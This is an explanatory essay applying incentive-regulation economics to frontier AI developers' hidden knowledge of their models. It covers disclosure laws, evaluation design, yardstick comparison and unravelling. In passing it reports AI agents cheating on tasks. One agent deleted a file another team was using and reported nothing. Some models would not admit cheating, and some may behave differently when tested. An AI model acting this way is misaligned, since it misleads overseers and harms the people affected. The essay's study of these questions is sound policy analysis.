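# Regulating AI developers who know more about their models' capabilities than regulators do

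## What AI developers know that regulators do not

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually learn what a model can do before any government does. They build the model, run the tests, and decide which results to share. A regulator who wants to limit the dangers of such models therefore depends on the firms it regulates for most of the facts, and those firms have a financial stake in its conclusions. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mainly for electricity, water and telephone monopolies. Their field, incentive regulation, covers how to write rules that make it worthwhile for a better-informed firm to reveal what it knows, and how much this costs everyone else.

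On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies "promptly reported" them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The government had already acted on the reports on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

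The joint statement cites no law that obliged either company to come forward. Officials learned of the weaknesses because the developers told them, and people outside that conversation learned much less. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, took stock on 4 December: the agency that owns the civilian cryptography standards had put out one statement, which named no algorithms, and academic cryptographers were mostly silent. For a few days reporters could not even tell whether the government's warning concerned research that Anthropic had published in late November on another branch of cryptography. (It did not, according to the joint statement.)

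This disclosure was probably easier to make than most. The flaws were in mathematics that neither company had designed. Both companies also rely on the affected systems, and they now plan to move their own to the new standards by mid-2027. A developer who finds that its own model deceives testers, or that an expensive safeguard does not work, has more to lose by reporting it. If both companies had kept quiet about the cryptography, no agency would have had reason to look for a report.

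### The kinds of private information

Economists use the term private information for facts or beliefs that a firm holds and its regulator cannot observe directly. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study requested by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI labs "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, listed what developers could usefully tell governments, including the design of training runs still under way, near misses and failures of internal safety procedures. They described an "information deficit" between industry and government, and cited as a symptom the early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which left out foundation models (the general models on which chatbots run).

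Test results are the most obvious thing developers know that regulators do not. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest capabilities in that area. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) discussed the announcement alongside the company's plans to go public. OpenAI had to persuade investors that the business was sound and governments that the model was safe, and the test result was relevant to both.

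Outsiders can see a model's test scores more easily than how much effort its developer put into testing and monitoring it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In late August OpenAI acknowledged in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An outsider can observe that a breach happened, but the developer has to volunteer how closely anyone was watching beforehand and how many hours went into testing the setup.

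Regulators also may not know what a firm believes about a risk, which can differ from what it says in public. The best-documented case comes from the oil industry. Bommasani and colleagues recount that researchers at ExxonMobil modelled the course of global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called climate projections uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, published a booklet that played down climate risk, six months after a Stanford engineer told its own task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The oil case shows that a firm's private beliefs and public statements can differ, but nobody has published a comparable set of internal papers from an AI company that would show whether this has happened in AI.

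Developers also have private knowledge of how much safeguards reduce a model's usefulness. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that frontier developers often keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research because unrestricted models are more useful to the people using them. A company with both versions can compare them to measure the effect of the restrictions. A regulator who is told that a proposed safeguard would ruin the product can't test that claim in the same way without access to both versions.

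### Models that only the developer uses

Kwon and Casper discussed those helpful-only versions as part of the larger problem of internal deployment, meaning use of a model only inside the organisation that built it. A public release produces evidence whether or not the developer cooperates, because users complain, researchers probe the model, and journalists and competitors examine it. Internal deployment produces none of this evidence, yet models used internally often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than those on sale, such as access to the company's code or the ability to launch training runs. Internal use can also be extensive. By the time Kwon and Casper wrote, Anthropic's chief executive had estimated that AI generated roughly 90 per cent of the company's internal code.

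Kwon and Casper read four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a bill in the US Congress. All four left gaps. The two state laws require large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. But developers must review risks before internal use when they plan to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and neither law defines the word. Each developer also sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may have quite different abilities, although no single change met the company's criteria for a new disclosure. In the EU, a detailed report on a model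 is due only when the developer places that model on the market.

Officials cannot compel a firm to disclose how much computing power it used in training or what its models can do until they establish that the law covers the firm, but they need those facts to establish that. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself, but only from developers they already know to ask. New York partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to register, which identifies the developers without revealing what they are running. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

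The paper analyzes legal texts and dates from the month California's law came into force, so it cannot show how much the quarterly summaries leave out in practice. But the gap does exist, since the cryptographic weaknesses of December came out of unreleased models.

### A contractor who alone knows the cost

A roofing job illustrates two terms from incentive regulation. A homeowner needs a new roof, which is worth well over $10,000 to her. The job will cost the contractor either $6,000 or $10,000, depending on the state of the beams. He has inspected the beams and knows the cost, but she doesn't. A contractor's type is the hidden fact that distinguishes him from other contractors, here whether his cost is low or high. Economists call the problems that hidden facts cause adverse selection.

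Asking the contractor what the job costs does not help by itself. If the owner promises to pay whatever he says, he will say $10,000 in either case. If she offers a flat $6,000, a low-cost contractor may accept, but a high-cost one will refuse and the roof will not get fixed. Her offer has to leave him better off taking the job than refusing it, a condition known as the participation constraint. She may therefore end up paying $10,000 to any contractor, which gives a low-cost one $4,000 more than his costs. This is his information rent, the profit he keeps because she must give him a reason not to misreport. She also learns nothing about the beams, because both types accept the same terms, an outcome economists call pooling.

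To learn the contractor's type, the homeowner needs an incentive-compatible offer, meaning that each type does best by choosing the option meant for it. Paying $6,000 to a contractor who admits to low costs and $10,000 to one who claims high costs isn't incentive-compatible, because a low-cost contractor would lose $4,000 by telling the truth. She can shrink the low-cost contractor's rent by giving anyone who claims high costs a smaller job, on which a cost advantage is worth less, but if the beams really are bad, only half the roof gets done.

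Moral hazard is the separate problem of hidden actions. After a homeowner signs a contract, her roofer may skimp on the waterproof layer under the tiles, where she will never look. Asking about his costs won't prevent this. She might hold back part of the payment until the roof has survived a winter, although a storm can also ruin a carefully built roof.

The arrangement also depends on commitment, her ability to bind herself to terms she will later be tempted to change. Suppose she persuades him to be honest by letting him keep his $4,000, and next year she wants the garage done. She now knows his costs and has a strong reason to offer him the bare minimum. If he expects that, he will lie this year and say the beams are bad.

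The regulator is in the homeowner's position and the developer in the contractor's. The developer's type may be a low or high cost of safeguards, or a safe or dangerous model, and the moral hazard is careless testing. A developer can refuse the job by leaving the jurisdiction or keeping a model for internal use. Its rent will usually be a lighter obligation or an earlier release than a fully informed regulator would have allowed, rather than a payment from the state. The analogy is imperfect because a leaking roof harms the homeowner herself, whereas a dangerous model mostly harms people who had no part in the bargain. The contractor also knows his costs exactly, while Kolt and colleagues describe the capabilities of frontier systems as often unpredictable, so a developer can misreport its type without lying.

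### Where the theory comes from

Martin Loeb and Wesley Magat proposed in 1979 paying a monopoly, on top of its sales revenue, a sum equal to the benefit that consumers get at the price it sets. The firm's profit then equals the total gain to society, so a firm that cares only about profit picks the price that a fully informed regulator would have picked. But the firm keeps the entire gain, a problem that David Baron and Roger Myerson addressed in 1982. In the notation of Armstrong and Sappington's 2005 survey, *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, the regulator maximises S + αR, where S is the benefit to consumers, R is the firm's rent, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the value the regulator puts on a dollar of rent. If α is 1, Loeb and Magat's scheme is ideal. If α is lower, the regulator does best to accept an inefficiently high price whenever the firm reports high costs,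 because this leaves less rent to a firm whose costs are low. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added hidden effort in 1986. Their regulator can read the firm's costs in its accounts but cannot tell how hard the managers worked to reduce them, so the regulator faces both adverse selection and moral hazard.

The harm from a regulator's ignorance depends a good deal on what it doesn't know. Armstrong and Sappington analyze a case where the regulator knows a firm's costs but not the demand for its product. If each extra unit costs the same to make, the regulator can set the price at that cost, cover the firm's overheads, and do as well as if it knew the demand. The firm gains nothing by lying about demand, because those terms don't depend on what it reports.

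Utilities are the usual comparison because the theorists had them in mind. In electricity, gas, water and telecommunications, technology often favours one supplier or a few, governments regulate them directly, and the firm knows more than its regulator because it runs the plant and deals with customers every day. Drugs are another comparison because the hidden information concerns the product's safety. Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing, as Kwon and Casper point out, so the regulator sees evidence well before the public can buy the drug.

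Neither comparison fully applies to AI. AI regulators do not set prices. The theory also assumes, as Armstrong and Sappington state explicitly, that a regulator who doesn't know the firm's type still knows the possible types and how likely each one is. The homeowner knew that the answer was $6,000 or $10,000, but no official in early 2026 had a list of what an unreleased model might be able to do, with a probability for each capability.

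### The rules in force and the idea of "trust but verify"

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents it as a way to generate evidence. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate those models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*).

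The US federal government has so far relied on a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

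SB 53 follows a formula, "trust but verify", that Bommasani and colleagues had proposed to California in June 2025. They drew it partly from the history of the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, while from 1954 the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild one-line warning on the packet, and the companies' internal papers came out only after decades of lawsuits. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, but that someone independent also had to check, because the tobacco firms had distorted public understanding even when good evidence was available.

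*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper whose lead author is Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It trusts developers, who hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it relies on public bodies to verify their claims. Loeb and Magat similarly left the decision to the party with the knowledge, but they could do so because their payment first made the firm's interest the same as society's. SB 53 makes no such payment, so it depends heavily on verification.

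Sources disagree about how much verification SB 53 provides for. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that the statute offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Kwon and Casper, who have no competing bill to promote, also found no independent verification mechanism in the text. Ziosi and Singer's team describes the approach as one that empowers government to verify. The critics have the stronger case about the statute's own provisions, because the power to act on a false report is of little use to an office that cannot tell the report is false. The Carnegie team nearly concedes this when it says California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation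 and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

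## Working out which way a developer will shade its reports

A regulator that can check only a few of a developer's claims has to decide which ones to doubt. It can often do this before any report arrives by asking what the developer would gain from each possible answer under the rule. Similarly, a homeowner can predict, without seeing the roof beams, that a contractor who is paid whatever he asks will say they are rotten.

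### Which report pays under which rule

A developer may gain from overstating a fact under one rule and understating it under another. If a rule excuses developers from installing safeguards that cost too much, a developer will overstate the cost. If regulators license only companies that can afford to protect their models, the same developer will understate it.

| What the developer knows | Rule or audience | Report that pays |
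|---|---|---|
| Cost of safeguards | High costs excuse a developer from a requirement | The cost is high |
| Cost of safeguards | Only developers that can afford safeguards get a licence | The cost is low |
| Danger of its own model | Danger delays release | The model is safe |
| Care it took in testing | Penalties after an accident depend on care | We tested thoroughly |
| Its beliefs about future harm | Taxes fall as stated pessimism rises | We are very worried |
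| What its model can do | Investors and customers pay for capability | The model is powerful |

The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have studied taxes on AI developers. Suppose a regulator thinks developers are too optimistic about future harm, and taxes each one according to how far its stated concern falls short of society's. A developer that reports more concern then pays less tax, so even an optimistic one will claim to be worried.

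A developer can benefit from overstating danger even without a tax. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", meaning that it advertises its products by making them sound frightening. Outsiders can't test whether that is Anthropic's motive, but the incentive exists, because making a product sound frightening also makes it sound impressive.

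The table lists the ways a developer may be tempted to shade its reports, but a developer may resist. Still, a statement that burdens the developer under the current rule deserves more trust than one that saves it money. Once OpenAI had called Astra's strongest hacking abilities critical, it had to limit access to them. That makes the admission more believable than a clean result would have been, although it also advertised the model's power to future shareholders.

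### Reasons to lie in both directions

Tracy Lewis and David Sappington worked out in 1989 what happens when a firm's reason to exaggerate runs up against a reason to understate, a situation they called countervailing incentives. Armstrong and Sappington give the exact condition under which the two cancel out. A monopoly has either low or high running costs per unit, c<sub>L</sub> or c<sub>H</sub>, and only the firm knows which. The firm with low running costs has higher fixed costs, as a hydroelectric dam does compared with a gas plant. Write Δc for the difference in running costs, ΔF for the difference in fixed costs, and Q(p) for the number of units customers buy at price p. The regulator would like to set the price equal to the running cost and reimburse the fixed cost, which leaves no rent. It can do so, and hear the truth, if

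Δc × Q(c<sub>H</sub>) ≤ ΔF ≤ Δc × Q(c<sub>L</sub>).

Suppose running costs are $4 or $6 a unit, and customers buy 150 units at $4 but only 100 at $6. The condition then requires ΔF to lie between $200 and $300. If ΔF is $250, a $4 firm that claims to be a $6 firm makes an extra $2 on each of 100 units but gives up $250 in reimbursement, so it loses $50 by lying. A $6 firm that claims to be a $4 firm collects the extra $250 but loses $2 on each of 150 units, so it also loses $50. If ΔF were only $100, the $4 firm would exaggerate its running costs. If it were $350, the $6 firm would understate them. Armstrong and Sappington conclude that a regulator may gain by creating this tension on purpose.

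AI developers face a similar tension, because they want to look capable to investors and harmless to regulators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that claiming a breakthrough adds $3 billion to the value of a developer that has made one, but only $1 billion to the value of a developer that hasn't, since its customers will soon find out. If the claim also brings safety obligations that cost $2 billion, only the developer that has made a breakthrough will claim one. If the obligations cost $0.5 billion, the other developer would falsely claim one too, and if they cost $4 billion, even the developer with a real breakthrough would keep quiet about it.

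A developer's claims to investors limit what it can tell regulators only if both sets of claims concern the same fact. A developer can tell investors that its model is brilliant and tell regulators that the model is harmless without contradicting itself, unless the ability being promoted is itself dangerous, such as hacking or speeding up AI research.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's stock market filings in autumn 2026 contained a claim of this kind. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) offered 825 million shares from the company and some of its shareholders at an estimated $70 to $78 each, roughly $58 to $64 billion in all. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power. Anthropic therefore badly needed investors'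 confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the first version of the filing as making self-improving AI the core business plan while "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

The same acceleration counts as a warning sign in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary. The policy sets the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress through AI-assisted research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's wording changed. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it said that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of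 progress. Zinner points out that these last two statements can both be true, because the policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

Anthropic's public risk report in August had described a smaller acceleration, of less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit evaluator that read the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and thought the public version understated the speed-up. A company trying to stay under the threshold would have understated it in August, and a company selling shares would gain from November's statement. But Anthropic's research may have sped up in between. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic redacted forecasts that bear on the question.

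Anthropic's safety obligations probably gave it only a weak reason to understate its models' capabilities in any case. It wrote the obligations itself and amended the policy containing them four times between April and July 2026. Admitting that it had met its own threshold had milder consequences for Anthropic than the same admission would have for a developer whose regulator could then delay a release.

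### Developers who do not know their own models

The whole approach assumes that a firm knows its type, and Anthropic's remark that it had missed an earlier acceleration is a reason to doubt this. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, argues that people inside AI companies are still learning what their technologies can do. She draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. By her count, the EU's AI Act used "risk" 767 times and mentioned uncertainty only in the legal sense. She thinks its drafters assumed that developers already understand the dangers clearly.

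Howell is right that developers' knowledge has gaps. Even with the unredacted report, METR could say only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The two organisations shared much of this uncertainty, so no rule that rewards honesty could have removed that shared part.

The theory also holds if a developer's type is its best estimate of its model's dangers rather than the true dangers. A developer with a rough idea of those dangers still knows more than a regulator with none, and it has the same temptations to shade its report. But if a regulator punishes every report that turns out to be wrong, it will also punish honest mistakes, and developers will learn to write vaguely.

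A developer can also choose not to learn about a danger. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a danger that would delay a release at a cost of $50 million. A developer that must report whatever it finds expects to lose $6 million by running the test, so it would rather skip it unless it fears an accident later. Requiring honest reports doesn't help if the developer has avoided learning anything it would have to report. The regulator's problem is now a hidden action (whether the developer tests) rather than a hidden fact (what the developer knows), so the regulator has to require the test itself.

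### Tests for a developer who knows more than the tester

A regulator that requires tests has to choose them, and the developer may know of dangers the regulator hasn't thought of. In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Truong, Wang and colleagues look for a way to make the developer act on that knowledge without having to reveal it. In their setup, the developer wants a high score, and the evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society. The evaluator has tests for only some of those tasks.

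If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tests, the developer trains for the list. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list can guarantee the best result for society while some tasks remain unknown to the evaluator. If the evaluator instead draws one test at random from a secret collection, the developer has to guess what the collection holds, and does best by preparing for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks that task is to be drawn. A well-informed developer that believes the evaluator is equally well informed will therefore prepare for dangers the evaluator has never heard of. Society's loss compared with the ideal model is at most 4B × d, where B is the largest difference in score that any task can produce between two models, and d, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how far the developer's guess departs from the real importance of the tasks.

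A single random test gives a noisy score. Drawing k tests cuts the variance to roughly 1/k, but the developer sees more of the collection each round and gradually learns what to train for. Truong and colleagues propose to keep adding tests wherever incident reports or users' complaints expose a gap. They simulated this with 400 tasks built from AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam. The tasks drew on eight skills, and the evaluator began with tests for only four. The developer's training drifted further from society's interests every round if the evaluator never updated its collection, but with updates the drift rose at first and then shrank. The worst combination was to reveal many tests and update them rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks.

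The result depends on the developer believing that the evaluator knows a lot. A developer that thinks a government office knows little has no reason to prepare for anything beyond that. In this theory, the developer also always improves its model's real performance, but an actual model might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Secret tests are also harder for the public to audit, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge.

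### Comparing firms with one another

A regulator can also learn about a firm from its rivals. In 1985 Andrei Shleifer proposed yardstick competition for local monopolies that do the same job in different places. The regulator can see each firm's running costs and its spending on cost reduction, but doesn't know how low the costs could go. In Shleifer's scheme, as Armstrong and Sappington describe it, the regulator sets each firm's price at the average running cost of the other firms and pays it the average of what the others spent on cutting costs. If three water companies have costs of $5, $6 and $7 a unit, they may charge $6.50, $6 and $5.50. No firm's own costs affect its price, so each keeps every dollar it saves. If the firms are alike, all of them cut costs to the efficient level and none earns a rent.

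A regulator that can't observe firms' costs can compare their reports. Suppose that when firm A's costs are low, firm B's are low 80 per cent of the time, and that when A's are high, B's are low only 40 per cent of the time. Whenever A reports high costs, the regulator offers it a side bet. A wins $20 if B also reports high costs and loses $30 if B reports low ones. Provided B is truthful, an honest high-cost A breaks even on average. A low-cost A that lies loses $20 on average, so the bet deters any lie that would gain it less than that. The weaker the link between the firms' costs, the larger the stakes must be. If B's costs are low only 45 per cent of the time when A's are low, the same bet costs a liar an average of $2.50. Restoring the $20 loss would take stakes eight times as large, which firms may be unable to pay.

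The worst weakness is collusion. If A and B both always report high costs, both bets pay out and the regulator learns nothing. Thomas Tangerås showed in 2002 that when firms can coordinate, yardstick competition becomes almost worthless as their private information becomes identical, even though identical firms are the ones a regulator would most like to compare. Yardsticks also discourage firms from sharing improvements, because a water company that helps its neighbours cut costs lowers the price it is allowed to charge.

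AI regulators could use a yardstick by asking every frontier developer how much a given safeguard reduces its models' usefulness. But there are only a few frontier developers, their models differ, and they talk to each other, as Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement on cryptography shows. A yardstick could also discourage developers from sharing safety research, if one developer's discovery of a safeguard that preserves more usefulness raised the standard for all of them.

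### How more rivals can mean less information

Yardstick schemes need payments or penalties that the regulator fixes in advance. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, ask what a regulator can learn from rival firms when it has neither. In their theory, an incumbent dominates an existing market where the other firms, the entrants, earn nothing. The regulator must decide whether to allow a new technology. The quality of each firm's new product is random and independent of the others. The firms know the quality of every product, but the regulator doesn't. If the regulator approves the technology, the firm with the best new product takes the whole market and earns a profit equal to that product's quality. The regulator also values quality, but suffers an extra loss if it falls below a safety floor. The firms can offer only cheap talk, meaning statements that are free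 to make and impossible to verify. Each firm recommends whichever decision earns it the most, and stays silent if it can't gain either way.

An entrant gains from approval whenever it would win the new market, even with a harmful product, so the regulator learns nothing about quality from its endorsement. The incumbent already has a product that the new technology could displace, so it recommends approval only if its new product would beat both its old one and its rivals' products. The regulator can therefore trust the incumbent when it recommends approval. When the incumbent recommends against approval, the regulator can't tell whether the technology is bad or a rival is better at it.

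Adding competitors makes the incumbent less likely to say yes, even though it makes a good product more likely. Suppose each of n firms has a 50% chance of having a new product that is better than the old one, and the regulator approves a product only if it receives good news. Then the incumbent says yes with probability (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/n.

| Firms | Chance that some firm has a better product | Chance that the regulator approves |
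|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

A regulator that fears harm less will switch to approving by default once there are enough firms, since the best of many products is probably good. It then blocks the technology only if no firm speaks up for it, and its mistakes change from missing good products to letting in harmful ones. Callander and Li find that below the switching point, the regulator does best by giving the incumbent a monopoly. Their historical example is FM radio. In the 1930s the incumbent broadcaster RCA told American regulators that FM would interfere with AM radio and television, and the resulting restrictions delayed FM for more than a decade.

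Callander and Li propose three remedies:

- The regulator can protect the incumbent from competition for a limited time. With ten years of protection and a discount factor of 0.9 a year, an incumbent would recommend a technology that earns it 100 a year until rivals take over, in preference to an alternative that earns it 60 a year for ever. It would still hold back if the alternative earned 70.
- Entrants can compete in the existing market first. Whoever wins there has something to lose, and so becomes worth listening to.
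- The incumbent can buy the entrant with the best product and then recommend it honestly. In the basic theory it pays nothing, because the entrant can't win approval alone. Callander and Li note that this would destroy entrants' reason to innovate, so they would need more bargaining power.

The theory depends heavily on the assumption that firms with nothing to gain stay silent. With three or more firms, the theory also allows an outcome in which everyone tells the truth, because the regulator can spot a single liar. Callander and Li set this outcome aside as unrealistic, since it requires losing firms to lobby for someone else's benefit. They also exclude technologies that firms can try out on a small scale or support with hard evidence. They offer AI as a leading example, but the theory fits AI's long-run effects on society better than hacking skill, which a developer can demonstrate in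 a test. AI companies also mostly release models without asking permission, so the half of the theory in which regulators approve by default is closer to their situation. In that case, more competition makes it less likely that anyone warns the regulator about a harmful product.

Callander and Li find that some competition may help when firms are themselves unsure about the technology. An incumbent that recommends approval despite strong rivals must expect its product to be very good, which reassures a cautious regulator.

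### Cheating rates across developers

Regulators can also compare what developers' models do, which makes collusion over reports harder. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published one such comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, for 20 models across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and reported nothing. Averaged over all 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

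If a developer tells a regulator that no one can get cheating on such tasks below 10 per cent, the regulator can use these figures to point to three models with lower rates. The figures don't show what it took to achieve those low rates. They also don't identify careful developers, since the rates of two Google models differ by more than those of most pairs of companies.

The ranking may also change with the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it examined cheating on hacking tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report, gives cheating rates from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent, with all three OpenAI models cheating more often than both Anthropic models. This reverses the order at the top of Gray Swan's ranking. The two results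 don't contradict each other, because the institute tested older models on different tasks, but a regulator that had seen only one result would have drawn the wrong general lesson.

The auditor's method matters at least as much. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites earlier audits on hacking tasks that found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs and 3.4 per cent of successful runs. Kouremetis's team at the security company Dreadnode checked 1,518 runs one by one and found cheating in 37.1 per cent of the successes when the models had ordinary instructions. Stern warnings in the prompt cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. A developer that reports its own cheating rate can therefore lower it a good deal by choosing the prompt, without changing the model. A regulator that wants to compare developers needs to use the same tasks, instructions and checking method for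 all of them.

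## Deciding what developers must disclose

Regulators may not need to require disclosure. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a firm with solid evidence about its product will publish it voluntarily, because buyers assume the worst of a firm that stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, developers would publish their test results without being required to.

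### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose three developers have models with safety scores of 90, 50 and 40 out of 100. Each developer knows its own model's score and can publish proof of it or say nothing, but can't fake a result. Outsiders know the three scores but not which model has which. The safer they think a model is, the more customers buy it and the less a regulator demands of its developer.

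If three developers whose models score 90, 50 and 40 all stay silent, outsiders credit each model with the average, 60. The developer with 90 gains 30 points by publishing, so it does. Outsiders now know that the two silent developers have 50 and 40, and credit each with 45. The developer with 50 gains 5 points by publishing, so it does too. Everyone can then work out that the last developer has 40, so the regulator learns all three scores and no developer keeps any information rent.

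The chain stops early if publishing hurts the developer enough. Suppose a detailed report helps rivals so much that a developer loses the equivalent of 15 points by publishing it. The developer with 90 still publishes, because it ends up with 75 instead of the 60 it would get by staying silent. The developer with 50 would get 35 by publishing and 45 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and outsiders can't tell it from the developer with 40.

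Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the chain of disclosures can also stop when publishing is free, if outsiders don't know whether a firm has any evidence. If the example also includes three developers that have never tested their models, which would score 60 on average, the developer with 90 publishes and the other five stay silent. Outsiders then estimate each silent developer's score at (3 × 60 + 50 + 40) / 5 = 54. The developer with 50 therefore has no reason to publish, and the one with 40 gains 14 points by passing for a developer without results. Dye's case resembles frontier AI more than Grossman's and Milgrom's do, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run on an unreleased model.

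Readers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or withhold it. The second player guessed the number and earned more for accuracy, while the first earned more the higher the guess. The first players showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and the second players guessed too high when a number was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. In a follow-up game, the first player had to report the number truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. The first players chose complicated reports more than half the time and earned more by doing so, because the second players made mistakes reading them. A law that requires disclosure therefore also needs to specify the format.

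A regulator can avoid the guessers' mistake by announcing in advance that it will treat a missing result as a bad one, but it can't make investors and customers do the same. They may also disagree with the regulator about which results are bad, since a result showing that a model is dangerously good at hacking can impress customers.

### An experiment with AI "lemons"

Economists call a product with hidden defects a lemon, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ordinary users avoid AI lemons when they get no, partial or full information. The 330 online participants each made 30 decisions about skin-cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. For each one, they could use their own judgment or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. In earlier studies, people's own judgment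 was 50 to 60 per cent accurate. Good AI systems were right 90 per cent of the time and lemons 15 per cent. Each correct answer earned 30 coins.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy label. A third of the lemons were also labelled as highly accurate, much as a model can do well on a benchmark and badly elsewhere.

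| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a system with a high label is good | Extra coins from labels, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 36 |
| 6 | 67% | 24 |
| 9 | 25% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

The labels didn't change how often participants used AI, but they helped them pick better systems. Participants who had labels and faced six lemons did about as well as those who faced three lemons without labels. Participants without labels learned little from experience. Even after many rounds, they overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. This poor learning is a reason not to rely on a developer's reputation alone.

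Another 30 participants faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty. They earned 91 coins more per ten decisions than those who saw only names. Yet they delegated only 58 per cent of their decisions, so they lost about a fifth of what they could have earned.

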